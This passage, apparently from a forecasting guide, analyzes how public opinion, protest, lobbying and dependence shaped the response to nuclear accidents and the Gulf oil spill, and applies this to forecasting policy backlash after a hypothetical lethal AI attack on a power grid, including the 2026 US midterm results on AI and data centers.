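The Soviet government hid the Chernobyl accident for two days, and GZERO Media (2026) argues that the cover-up destroyed public faith in the government's promise of openness. In Ukraine, anti-nuclear protest became a relatively safe way to oppose rule from Moscow. The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* attributes the size of the 1989 protests to their link with anti-Soviet feeling. In December 1991, more than 90% of Ukrainian voters chose independence. The new country came to rely on its reactors for electricity.

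Chernobyl's part in the breakup of the Soviet Union is easy to exaggerate. About 70% of the fallout landed in Belarus, where 83% of voters chose to preserve the Union in March 1991. Lithuania received far less and was the first republic to declare independence. Lithuanians had protested against their own Chernobyl-type reactor, but kept it running for almost two decades after independence. The accident seems to have given existing national movements a grievance to organize around. The case shows that officials who conceal a disaster can turn anger at a technology into anger at the government, and that the anger at the technology may fade once the government changes.

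### Why opinion and protest aren't enough

Thurner and colleagues compared public opinion, protest and Green parties across Western Europe in *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* (2017) and concluded that neither critical public opinion nor large protests are enough to produce an anti-nuclear policy. This leaves open whether either is necessary and what else is needed.

West Germany had strong opposition and large protests after Chernobyl, yet its federal government closed no plants. In an interview with Clean Energy Wire, *Nuclear power wouldn't have stood a chance*, the historian Karena Kalmbach says Chernobyl became an argument for a phase-out inside the federal government only in 1998, when the Social Democrats and Greens took office. Kalmbach also doubts that the accident was essential, since the movement was already strong enough to stop new plants. After Fukushima in 2011, a conservative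 government acted within days because it feared losing votes. A forecast therefore needs to consider which party will be in office after the disaster and whether it would lose more by acting or by refusing.

### The fall in reactor building after Chernobyl

Governments can also restrict a technology through rules and delays that voters hardly notice. Few researchers have tried to measure this for nuclear accidents, and *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) counted only a handful of statistical studies. The most detailed study since then, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* by Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), argues that fossil fuel interests used the fear of Chernobyl to hold back nuclear power, their competitor.

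One study compared the growth in operating nuclear reactors before and after 1986 in 34 countries, allowing for national income. Growth fell by about 1.2 reactors per country per year in the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, and by about 0.3 in the other 19.

Researchers matched donations from fossil fuel companies with more than 37,000 records of how members of Congress voted on nuclear bills from 1979 to 2014. They compared each member with his or her own record to remove the effect of lasting differences, such as representing a coal state. After Chernobyl, members supported nuclear power less when they received more fossil fuel money, mainly in close votes. They had not done so before the accident. Newspapers that carried more fossil fuel advertising also published more anti-nuclear articles after the accident. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions became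 much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but they didn't speak more about other safety issues.

The evidence that these interests became more active is fairly strong, but the evidence that they caused the slowdown is weaker. Chernobyl affected every country in the comparison, so cheap oil or weak demand for electricity in the later 1980s could have produced the same pattern. American utilities had ordered no new reactors since 1978, eight years before the accident, so in the United States Chernobyl could only delay or cancel plants that were already under way. Donors may also have given money to politicians who were turning against nuclear power anyway.

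Other researchers stress local opposition. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with more environmentalist politics, while coal plants didn't. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* treats the accident as one factor among several. An earlier version of the study, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), traced the slowdown in democracies to longer construction delays and found a larger slowdown where fossil fuel reserves were large. That fits the lobbying account and is hard to explain by public fear alone. In Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), the economist Alex Tabarrok accepts that the lobbying happened but calls it "just how democracy works".

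No rival industry as rich as oil and coal would profit from a ban on AI. Unions, publishers and some software firms would gain from particular limits, but the largest political donors with a stake in AI are AI companies and their investors.

### Money from the AI industry

Donors from the AI industry disagree about regulation. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

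The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The spending against Bores may have helped defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

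The share of these groups' candidates who won is a misleading measure of their success because it includes many races their candidates were already favored to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry's main network could claim a success rate of 92%, but it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found, in a count the day after the election, that the side backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called.

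The main cause of those losses seems to have been a bad year for Republicans, since most Republicans backed by Public First lost as well. The losses therefore don't establish that voters were punishing AI money. Still, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in October that AI groups were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

### The November 2026 midterms

Polls before the election differed on which party voters trusted on AI, so either party could still claim the issue after a disaster. In April, a Fox News poll put the Democrats ahead by 51% to 46%, a gap within the margin of error (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). In September, a *New York Times*/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors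 Democrats* found a significant Democratic lead. In October, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found a small one.

Voters were much clearer about data centers. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 local measures in 10 states. Supporters of restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, used a different list and got nearly the same result. In Piqua, Ohio, voters also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported a Meta data center. These places don't represent the whole country, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where opponents have already organized. Support for restrictions averaged 76% when the ballot named data centers and 64% when it didn't.

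Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centers helped shape key races. Democrats also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on platforms that included hard-line positions on data centers (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). In Georgia, they gained control of the commission that regulates electricity prices (Ruddock, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, 2026).

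How much AI contributed to these victories is disputed. In an NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question was leading and combined AI with data centers. A poll for the campaign group Climate Power, which had an interest in the result, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). Lundry argues that the election was about affordability, and that data centers were the part of it people could see. Ruddock cautions that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race.

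Lundry's reading seems to fit the evidence best, since Democrats also had an unpopular president to run against. A better test would compare how the vote changed in counties with a disputed data center and in similar counties without one.

In Texas, a reversal like Merkel's ended worse for the incumbent. On September 21, six weeks before the election, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing data center permits. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had blamed him for the building boom and wanted a moratorium. Meyer and Schoen's findings suggest that such a move can keep some of a party's own supporters but persuades few others.

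### A movement to ban AI

The blog post *Artificial Debates* (2026) predicts that an ambitious politician will build a professional movement around a demand to ban AI outright. It gives three reasons. First, radical messages are easier to communicate than moderate ones, and social media has weakened the elites who used to hold such messages back. Second, many voters already agree, including two groups of worried Britons who together make up 45% of the population. Third, nobody has convincingly explained to the public why companies are building AI at all. The post also notes that the United States once banned alcohol for 13 years, even though many people liked drinking.

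Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) predicts a milder course, in which people demand action as abuses accumulate and policymakers respond with oversight. Existing parties would absorb the issue, as Merkel's did.

The 2026 results give some support to each side. Blanket bans on data centers won an average of 78% of the vote in four places, slightly more than the 74% for moratoriums and pauses in seven others, so the more radical demand doesn't seem to have lost votes. But residents were voting to keep a building out of their town, and could still use chatbots. The politicians who gained from the anger were mostly Democrats with ordinary platforms, and they didn't need a new party to do so.

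Prohibition is a better example of existing parties taking up a cause than of a new party succeeding. The Prohibition Party never won much more than 2% of the presidential vote. The Anti-Saloon League succeeded by endorsing, for more than 20 years, any Democrat or Republican who would vote to ban alcohol. An anti-AI movement in the United States would probably work similarly, through primaries and endorsements. Senator Sanders, who already has a bill to ban superintelligence, fits the description of an entrepreneur in *Artificial Debates* better than the founder of a new party would.

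Whether the governing party adopts a movement's demands also depends on what it would have to give up. Merkel could return to a nuclear phase-out that an earlier government had negotiated. A president who had relied on voluntary promises from AI companies, and whose party took money from their investors, would find it harder to reverse course. If both major parties defended the industry after a lethal attack, an outside movement would be much more likely.

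### The effect of electoral rules

Whether anger at AI produces a new party, a takeover of an old one or a referendum depends heavily on how a country votes.

| Rule | What opponents of AI would need | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional representation | A few percent of the national vote | Sweden's Greens won 20 of 349 seats with 5.5% in 1988 |
| Single-member districts | First place somewhere | Britain's Greens won about 15% in the 1989 European election and no seats |
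| Party primaries | A majority or plurality of one party's voters | Both leading candidates in the New York primary campaigned on AI safety |
| Referendums | Signatures, and sometimes a minimum turnout | Italy in 1987 and 2011; American towns in 2026 |

In the Netherlands, a party needs about 0.67% of the vote to win a seat in the lower house, so an anti-AI party could plausibly enter parliament at the first election after a disaster. In the United States, a new party formed to ban AI has perhaps a 2% chance of winning a seat in Congress within two years of the lethal grid attack. About half of the states allow citizens to put laws or constitutional amendments on the ballot. If those two years include a November general election, a statewide vote on AI agents or data centers in at least one of these states is much more likely, perhaps 60%.

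To estimate the effect on an ordinary election, a forecaster can multiply three numbers: the share of voters who consider AI the most important problem, the share of those who would change parties over it, and the difference between the shares of switchers going each way. Suppose that 25% of voters put AI first, 10% of them switch, and 70% of the switchers go to the opposition while 30% go to the governing party. The opposition gains

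0.25 × 0.10 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.01,

or 1 percentage point, which changes its margin by 2. If the governing party defended the industry and the opposition demanded a halt, 20% might switch and 90% of them might go to the opposition, which would gain 4 points. If both parties demanded a halt in the first week, the gain could be close to zero. All these figures assume an election within weeks of the attack. An attack in early 2027 would come more than 18 months before the next congressional elections, and by then far fewer than 25% of voters might still put AI first.

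## How dependence on a technology limits the backlash

People whose local economy depends on a technology may defend it after a disaster, even one that has hurt them. Step ten is to correct the forecast for this reliance, which takes three forms:

- Income: people earn their living from the technology, or their town does.
- Daily use: people use it at work or at home and would miss it.
- Infrastructure: a service such as electricity or hospital care can't run without it.

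The evidence is strongest for income, and most of it comes from one oil spill.

### The Deepwater Horizon spill

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. Nearly 5 million barrels of oil escaped before engineers capped the well in July. According to Pew Research Center (2015), the share of Americans who favored more offshore drilling fell from 63% in February 2010 to 44% in June, then recovered to 56% by December 2014.

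*Context and Place Effects in Environmental Public Opinion* (Bishop, 2013) used a 12-wave panel survey to find out whose opinions had changed. The first 11 waves covered about 2,700 adults around the 2008 presidential election, and the last covered about 1,200 in September and October 2010, after the spill. Only the September 2008 wave and the last wave asked about offshore drilling. Opposition rose from 24% to 35%, a switching rate of 14%, close to the 17% after Three Mile Island.

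In 2008, people in counties that depended on offshore drilling had much the same views on it as similar people elsewhere. After the spill, they were far less likely than those people to oppose it. Bishop measured dependence by the number of drilling jobs per 1,000 in the surrounding metropolitan area. For a politically moderate independent who had somewhat favored drilling in 2008, two more of these jobs per 1,000 lowered the chance of opposing it in 2010 by about 17 percentage points. For a similar person who had somewhat opposed it, the chance fell by more than 30 points. Bishop counted only three specialized occupations, so two jobs per 1,000 represent a much larger industry.

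These sizes are rough, because a national sample of 1,200 probably includes few people from such counties. The cause is also uncertain. Bishop argues that the spill made people think about what their community stood to lose. A federal moratorium on deepwater drilling, in force during almost all of the final interviews, may have done so more directly. Either way, a poll taken before a disaster could miss this effect completely. Even if people in AI company towns held ordinary views on AI before a disaster, a forecaster could not assume that they would react to it like everyone else.

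Bishop's results on gas prices come closest to showing how daily use of a technology affects backlash. In 2008, people who cared a lot about gas prices were less likely to oppose drilling. The relationship was weaker in 2010, and concern about gas prices didn't help predict who had changed their mind. People's need for gas seems to have protected the oil industry much less than their reliance on it for a living did.

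### Louisiana and Florida

For *In the Wake of the Spill* (2012), Hamilton, Safford and Ulrich surveyed about 1,000 Gulf residents in two coastal Louisiana parishes and 1,000 in three Florida Panhandle counties in late summer 2010. Overall, 39% favored a moratorium on deepwater drilling until the industry met new safety requirements, and 51% opposed one.

Louisianans had 82% lower odds of supporting the moratorium than Floridians with the same politics, ties to the oil industry and experience of the spill. For example, if 60% of a group of Floridians favored it, about 21% of otherwise similar Louisianans would. The two samples were almost equally Republican, and Louisianans more often said the spill had seriously hurt their family's finances.

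People who worked in oil and gas, or had a relative who did, had 53% lower odds of supporting the moratorium than others. The gap between the states remained after Hamilton and colleagues adjusted for this, so people seem to defend their area's main industry even when it doesn't pay their own wages. But the survey can't show how much of the gap arose after the spill, because Louisiana had welcomed offshore oil for decades while Florida fought it, and nobody had asked these residents about a moratorium beforehand.

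*Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue* reports that the 2010 deepwater drilling moratorium stopped work on 33 rigs and that Senator Mary Landrieu of Louisiana said it had created a "second economic disaster". The predicted job losses didn't happen. *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (Aldy 2014) found a net increase in employment and wages in Louisiana's coastal parishes, particularly those that relied most on oil. Cleanup spending may explain part of the increase. People had opposed the moratorium because of the economic harm they expected, so a forecaster should estimate both the harm people expect from a halt to AI and the harm it would actually cause.

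The Gulf oil spill changed opinion of drilling but did not clearly change how Americans saw the environment in general. *Environmental attitudes in the aftermath of the Gulf Oil Spill* (Farrow, Brinson and colleagues, 2016) compared a national sample of 616 people surveyed from May 2009 with another 790 surveyed from October 2010. Both groups rated ten statements, such as "humans are abusing the environment", and their total scores did not differ significantly. Along the Gulf, about a quarter of the people Hamilton and colleagues interviewed said the spill had changed their views on other environmental issues. The University of New Hampshire's *Gulf Coast Residents Say BP Oil Spill Changed Their Environmental Views* put the share at 35% among those the spill had hurt most financially. The two results are compatible because the Gulf residents lived close to the spill and were judging their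 own change of mind, which people do poorly.

National opinion also recovered before the people who had lost money did. Five years after the spill, researchers surveyed 351 residents of coastal Alabama and Florida. Most saw little economic recovery, and almost half saw little environmental recovery. Those who reported major effects, such as lost fishing income, were the least likely to think their community was recovering.

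### Whether people avoid bad news about what they depend on

Self-interest is the simplest explanation for Louisiana's response. Some psychologists would add system justification, people's tendency to see the institutions they live under as legitimate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Do People Defend Unjust, Inept, and Corrupt Systems?* lists four conditions that encourage it: a threat to the system, dependence on it, difficulty escaping it, and a lack of personal control.

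Shepherd and Kay (2012), in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, proposed that people who don't understand an issue feel dependent on the government to handle it, so they trust the government more and avoid information that might undermine that trust. In the first of five studies, 48 students read either a simple or a technical description of two experimental energy sources. Those who read the technical version trusted the government more to manage the energy sources, averaging 6.3 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.4 for those who read the simple version. A second study, of 46 students, found that feelings of dependence accounted for part of a similar difference.

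The next two studies looked at avoidance. Shepherd and Kay told some of 163 Americans that the country had 40 years of oil left, and the rest that it had 240. People who found energy policy complicated were more inclined to avoid the subject, but only if they had been given the 40-year figure. In the other study, 197 Americans read a simple or a complex account of the economy. The complex account made those hit hardest by the recession less interested in negative or vague news articles about the economy, but did not reduce their interest in positive ones. The last study tested the whole chain on 58 Canadians and supported it.

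Most of these samples were small, and several of the main results were barely significant. There seems to be no direct replication, and related experiments have done poorly:

- Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2019), in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, repeated an experiment in which people who felt less in control of their lives believed more strongly in a controlling God. The original had nine people per group. The new one had 829 in total, with Kay as a co-author, and found no effect.
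- *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* made 567 people feel dependent on their country, then presented environmental protection to some of them as a way to preserve its way of life. Among people who favored the status quo, this message did not produce the predicted rise in environmental intentions, though the results for signing petitions were more mixed.
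- FORRT's *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, an entry in a catalog of replications, records that two Japanese experiments failed to reproduce Kay's earlier findings on threats to the system.
- FORRT's *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance* records a large test that found no reliable tendency for disadvantaged people to defend the system more than others do.

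Avoidance doesn't explain the Gulf survey results well either. Louisianans were more likely than Floridians to say that the spill had harmed them and that rising seas threatened their community. They acknowledged the danger and still opposed the moratorium, which looks more like self-interest.

Even if the theory is right, it concerns dependence on a government, not on a technology. After an AI disaster, people who found AI bewildering might leave the matter to officials, so fewer would protest. But if those officials ordered a halt, people's trust in them would increase support for it. These experiments therefore don't justify lowering an estimate of support for a ban.

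### How much Americans rely on AI

Americans are using AI more even though about half of them are more worried than excited about it. A Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, covered in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, found that 49% used chatbots, up from about a third in 2024, and that 21% of workers used AI in their jobs, up from 16%. Democrats use AI at work more than Republicans but also worry about it more, so use doesn't guarantee support.

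Many of these users could manage without AI. Searching for information was the most common use of chatbots, and people could go back to an ordinary search engine. The 4% who used chatbots for companionship might find it much harder to lose them suddenly. The figure for workers combines people who occasionally draft an email with people whose whole job is to supervise AI agents, and counts of firms that use AI likewise don't separate light use from heavy dependence. A more useful survey would ask workers and firms what they would do if their AI systems stopped tomorrow, and how long they would need to recover.

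The average loss from a halt could look small. If the 21% of workers who use AI each save two hours in a 40-hour week, a halt would lose 0.21 × 2/40, or about 1% of all working hours. The two hours are an assumption, and the calculation leaves out the confusion of the first weeks. The losses would also be very uneven. A hospital that had replaced its scheduling staff with AI agents might have to cancel operations until it had hired and trained replacements.

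Infrastructure can be easier to give up than its share of supply suggests. Japan got more than a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power before Fukushima, but by May 2012 all its reactors were offline. Utilities burned imported gas and oil instead, and households and factories used less power. Researchers still dispute whether countries with a larger nuclear share reacted less strongly to the accident. Similarly, an AI system may be easier to give up if staff can still run the service by hand.

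### Resentment and partial bans

Dependence can also make people angrier, particularly if they never chose it. A patient can stop using a chatbot but has little say over whether a hospital uses AI agents. In Pew's survey, 60% of people who didn't use chatbots said they weren't interested in them. After a deadly attack on a power grid, these people might resent having been put at risk for a product they never wanted.

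The Gulf studies provide little support for this argument, though they hardly tested it. Florida's tourism businesses lost bookings because of another industry's oil, but people with ties to tourism were not significantly more likely than others to favor the moratorium. Bishop's survey included too few people from polluted counties without a drilling industry to tell whether they had turned against drilling.

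The evidence is better that a government will restrict new activity and leave existing activity alone. The Obama administration lifted its deepwater moratorium in October 2010, ahead of schedule. In December it extended a ban on oil development in the eastern Gulf and along the Atlantic coast for seven years, dropping a plan announced weeks before the Deepwater Horizon spill to open the eastern Gulf. Few existing jobs depended on drilling in those waters. A halt to new AI models would similarly spare most users, although it would hurt AI companies' employees and investors.

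### Adjusting a ban forecast

The forecaster should reduce the expected shift in opinion and leave the baseline alone. Current polls already include the views of people who use AI, so reducing the baseline as well would count their reliance twice. The adjusted shift is

(100 − baseline) × switching rate × (1 − dr)

where d is the share of people who depend on the technology and r is how much dependence lowers their switching rate, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (none of them switch).

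The table applies this to the lethal grid attack, using the central switching rate of 30%. The baseline for halting new models is the 30% of respondents who chose stopping in Quinnipiac's September poll. The 10% baseline for withdrawing chatbots is a guess, as are the shares of people who earn their living from AI.

| Proposal | Dependence | d | r | Support after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
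| Halt new models | No adjustment | 0 | 0 | 51% |
| Halt new models | Income, whole country | 0.02 | 1 | 51% |
| Halt new models | Income, an AI company town | 0.30 | 1 | 45% |
| Halt new models | Daily use | 0.49 | 0 | 51% |
| Withdraw chatbots | No adjustment | 0 | 0 | 37% |
| Withdraw chatbots | Daily use | 0.49 | 0.5 | 30% |

Setting r at 1 for income simplifies Bishop's finding. The 0.5 for daily use is a guess, and the gas price results suggest it could be too high. Income dependence hardly changes the national figure because few people earn their living from AI. But it could matter in Congress, where members from districts that rely on the industry may fight a halt as Landrieu did.

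Forecasts about infrastructure need a separate adjustment, because dependence on a technology limits what a government can safely do more than it limits what people want. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that the government will order AI agents out of power grids within a month. If utilities can return to human operators within a day, the estimate can stay at 40%. If they would need six months, the forecaster could reasonably cut the chance of removal within a month to 10% and move the other 30 points to a phase-out with a deadline.

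## How quickly the backlash fades

British opinion of nuclear power recovered from the Fukushima accident within months. In Japan, 50% to 60% of people opposed restarting the country's reactors for almost a decade, and opposition fell only after energy prices rose in 2022. The eleventh step in a forecast is to estimate how long each part of the backlash would last.

### Why attention fades

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" in which public interest in a problem rises and then falls. The cycle has five stages, illustrated here with the grid attack:

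1. Pre-problem: the danger exists, but few people outside the field pay attention.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm: the attack frightens the public, and politicians promise to solve the problem.
3. Realizing the costs: people learn that a solution means higher bills or giving up AI tools they use.
4. Gradual decline: people lose interest, and another problem takes over the news.
5. Post-problem: few people think about the attack, but the agencies and laws that followed it remain.

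*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's theory with 2,071 changes to American federal organizations between 1933 and 1982, such as the creation of an agency. In the policy areas with data for the decades on both sides of a peak, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it. This supports Downs's view that old problems "almost always receive a higher average level of attention" than undiscovered ones. But the comparison was not possible for the environment, Downs's own example, because activity there peaked in the 1970s, at the end of the data.

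In the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Power Coverage Focused Morbidly on Risk* (1994), Allan Mazur, a professor of public affairs, says that public opposition to risky technologies "rises and falls with the volume of reporting". By his account, even coverage that experts would find reassuring raises concern, and opposition should fade as coverage declines.

The evidence for Mazur's account is mixed. *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media* (Gutteling, 2005) compared media coverage of biotechnology with public reactions, and the data did not support the hypothesis. In France, opposition to nuclear power rose just after Fukushima and soon fell back. Support then grew during a presidential campaign that drew a lot of attention to nuclear power, the opposite of what Mazur would predict.

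Mazur measured public reaction indirectly, for example by the size of demonstrations and the number of threatening letters. His account may therefore explain protest better than private opinion. Even for protest, the cause could run the other way, with large demonstrations leading to news coverage.

### Opinion in the years after an accident

In 1988, Connie de Boer and Ineke Catsburg reviewed polls from around the time of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. They described a rebound, in which opinion returns toward its earlier level after a disaster. Poortinga summarizes this as a quick return to normal. Bauer and colleagues also report that opposition across Europe rose after Chernobyl and then fell back to its long-term trend. Other researchers have argued that accidents change opinion permanently.

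Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a return to normal. American opinion had been turning against nuclear power since the mid-1970s, so opposition could return to its earlier trend after Three Mile Island and still be higher than in the last poll before the accident. For example, if opposition was already growing by 2 points a year, it would be 6 points higher three years later even if the accident's own effect had completely disappeared.

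*Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* followed a Dutch panel whose attitudes shifted against nuclear power in the first month after the accident. Attitudes had become milder by the sixth month, but by the end of 1987 they were more negative than ever. Over the same period, participants came to think a catastrophic accident was increasingly likely. A forecaster who stopped polling after six months would have concluded that the backlash was fading.

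Good Authority's *Nuclear accidents and support for nuclear power* also reports a lasting change in Dutch election surveys. Voters turned sharply against new nuclear plants after Chernobyl, and the shift lasted about a decade. Almost nobody marched, as the protest counts showed, so public opinion can change for years without large protests.

Swiss opinion of nuclear energy hardly recovered in the three years after Fukushima. *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima* (Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic, 2016) analyzed telephone surveys of 657 people in 2012, 1,013 in 2013 and 1,000 in 2014. On a scale from 1 (in favor of nuclear energy) to 4 (against), the averages were 2.9, 2.9 and 2.8. The drop from 2013 to 2014 was statistically significant but only about a ninth of a standard deviation.

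Even that small improvement may be due to when the surveys took place. The 2012 and 2013 surveys were in March, around the anniversary of the accident, when people had probably just seen reports about it, while the 2014 survey ran from mid-May to June. The surveys also started a year after the accident, so they would have missed a quick rebound in the first months. In a separate yearly survey, worry about radioactive contamination rose from 5.1 in 2010 to 5.7 in 2011 on a scale from 1 to 10.

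Some attitudes can recover more than others after a disaster. *The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* (2018) reports a survey taken three years after Fukushima in an area the researchers had surveyed before. Acceptance of nuclear power, trust, and views of its risks and benefits had all partly or fully recovered. But people were still more opposed to a plant in their own city than before the accident, and they were much less tolerant of serious incidents than in the previous survey. After an AI disaster, people might similarly accept AI again in general but refuse to have agents in their local hospital or power company.

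### Japanese polls from 2013 to 2026

The *Asahi Shimbun*, a national newspaper, has polled the public every year since 2013 on restarting the reactors that Japan shut down after Fukushima. The table uses figures from World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts*, the South China Morning Post, NAMPA's *Over Half of Japanese Support Restarting Nuclear Power Plants* (2026), and Yamaguchi's *Fukushima Now (30)*. One row comes from another newspaper, the *Mainichi*.

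| Date | Newspaper | For restarting | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | *Asahi* | 28% | 58% |
| 2022 | *Asahi* | 38% | 47% |
| February 2023 | *Asahi* | 51% | 42% |
| February 2024 | *Asahi* | 50% | 35% |
| December 2025 | *Mainichi* | 48% | 21% |
| February 2026 | *Asahi* | 51% | 35% |

Yamaguchi, who opposes nuclear power, asks whether people simply forgot, but the timing suggests they did not. Forgetting should be gradual, whereas opposition stayed between 50% and 60% for years and then dropped quickly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine raised energy prices. In the 2023 poll, 81% said energy costs had become a heavier burden. Support also remained qualified, with people almost evenly split on building new reactors (45% for and 46% against).

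The 14-point gap in opposition between the two latest polls is too large to be a real change over two months. In the *Mainichi* poll, 31% chose neither side, compared with 14% in the *Asahi* poll, so the wording or the available answers probably differed. Comparing the 2013 *Asahi* figure with the 2025 *Mainichi* figure would overestimate the recovery.

### The return of nuclear power since 2022

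Opinion shifted toward nuclear power in much of Europe at the same time. *A return to grace for nuclear power in European public opinion* (Brugidou and Bouillet, 2023) reports that support rose between 2021 and 2022 by 18 points in Italy, 15 in Germany, 14 in Britain, 13 in Spain and 12 in Belgium. Brugidou and Bouillet attribute this mainly to the war and the cost of living, though support had been growing slowly in several surveys since 2019. Both are researchers at EDF, a French utility that runs reactors, but the Japanese polls also fit their explanation.

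Fear of nuclear power had not disappeared. In France, Germany and Britain, 60% to 70% of people still thought an underground waste site was dangerous for those living nearby. They seem to have given the benefits more weight without changing their minds about the risks. Opinion of AI could recover after a disaster for a similar reason, for example if a war or pandemic made people feel they needed it.

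Governments have since reversed or reconsidered several nuclear phase-outs. According to Századvég, a Hungarian think tank, Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden now plan to make new nuclear investments or extend the lives of existing plants, and Italy plans to build reactors again. Spain still intends to close its plants, but that policy has become less certain since a major power outage in 2025. Even in Austria, opposition to nuclear power has fallen from 78% in 2016 to 43%. In the United States, ANS's *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support* (2025) reports near-record support, although the details vary widely between surveys.

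nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), a reposted *Japan Times* article, reports that in July 2026 Japan's government set its first numerical targets for replacing reactors since the Fukushima accident: up to five by the 2040s and as many as 14 by the 2050s. By October, utilities had restarted 15 reactors, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). One of them, owned by Fukushima's operator, TEPCO, had been idle for almost 14 years.

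### Attention, protest, opinion and law

A forecast that "the backlash will fade within a year" combines outcomes that fade at very different speeds.

| Outcome | Evidence from nuclear accidents |
|---|---|
| News coverage | Within a year of Fukushima, Swiss newspapers covered the benefits of nuclear power about as much as before |
| Protest | Weekly rallies in Tokyo drew tens of thousands of people in mid-2012 but were far smaller years before they ended in 2021 |
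| Opinion | Recovery took months in Britain and about a decade in Japan |
| Law and policy | Japan dropped its phase-out after two years, while Italy has had no working reactors since 1990 |

Opposition can persist after news coverage falls, and the most common error is to treat a drop in coverage as a drop in opposition. Tokyo's rallies shrank while most Japanese still opposed restarting nuclear reactors. In Switzerland, coverage of nuclear power's benefits recovered while opinion barely moved. American views of nuclear safety even worsened when there was less to report. *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, by Bisconti Research, which polls for the nuclear industry, says that confidence in the safety of American plants stayed high until 2014, three years after Fukushima, and then declined until 2021. Bisconti suggests that the accident had stopped most building plans, leaving solar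 and wind to dominate the debate about climate change.

Falling news coverage is a better guide to the salience of AI than to people's opinions of it, because people are less likely to call something the country's biggest problem when they hear little about it. After an AI disaster, for example, the share who name AI as the biggest problem could fall from 25% to 5% within six months while the share who want to halt new models stays the same. Politicians would feel less pressure, but opposition could return to the news quickly after another incident.

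Because laws don't fade gradually, a forecaster should estimate the chance of repeal each year. If that chance is 10%, a law has a 59% chance of surviving five years (0.9⁵). Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023 even though support for nuclear power had risen. It did so because the phase-out was already law and the government had delayed it by only a few months. Europe's halt on new genetically modified crops lasted six years without a new public vote.

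Japan is a partial exception, because the government abandoned its nuclear phase-out after two years, while most people still opposed restarting reactors. The Star's *Embracing a nuclear-powered future* (2026) reports that restarts were still slow because reactors had to meet stricter safety rules and local authorities were reluctant to approve them. The rules and local resistance limited nuclear power for more than a decade.

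Losses can also sustain a local reaction after national opinion has recovered, as they did among Gulf residents five years after the oil spill. Forecasts should therefore assume that opinion will recover more slowly in the area hit by an AI disaster than in the country as a whole.

### A simple model of decay

A forecaster can divide the first shift in opinion into a part that lasts and a part that fades:

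S(t) = B + P + T × 2^(−t/h)

S is opposition at time t after the disaster, B is the baseline, P is the lasting shift, T is the temporary shift, and h is the half-life, the time it takes half the remaining temporary shift to disappear. If T is 10 points and h is six months, the temporary shift falls to 5 points after six months and 2.5 after a year. The first shift, estimated in the third step, equals P + T, so it doesn't show how much of the change will last.

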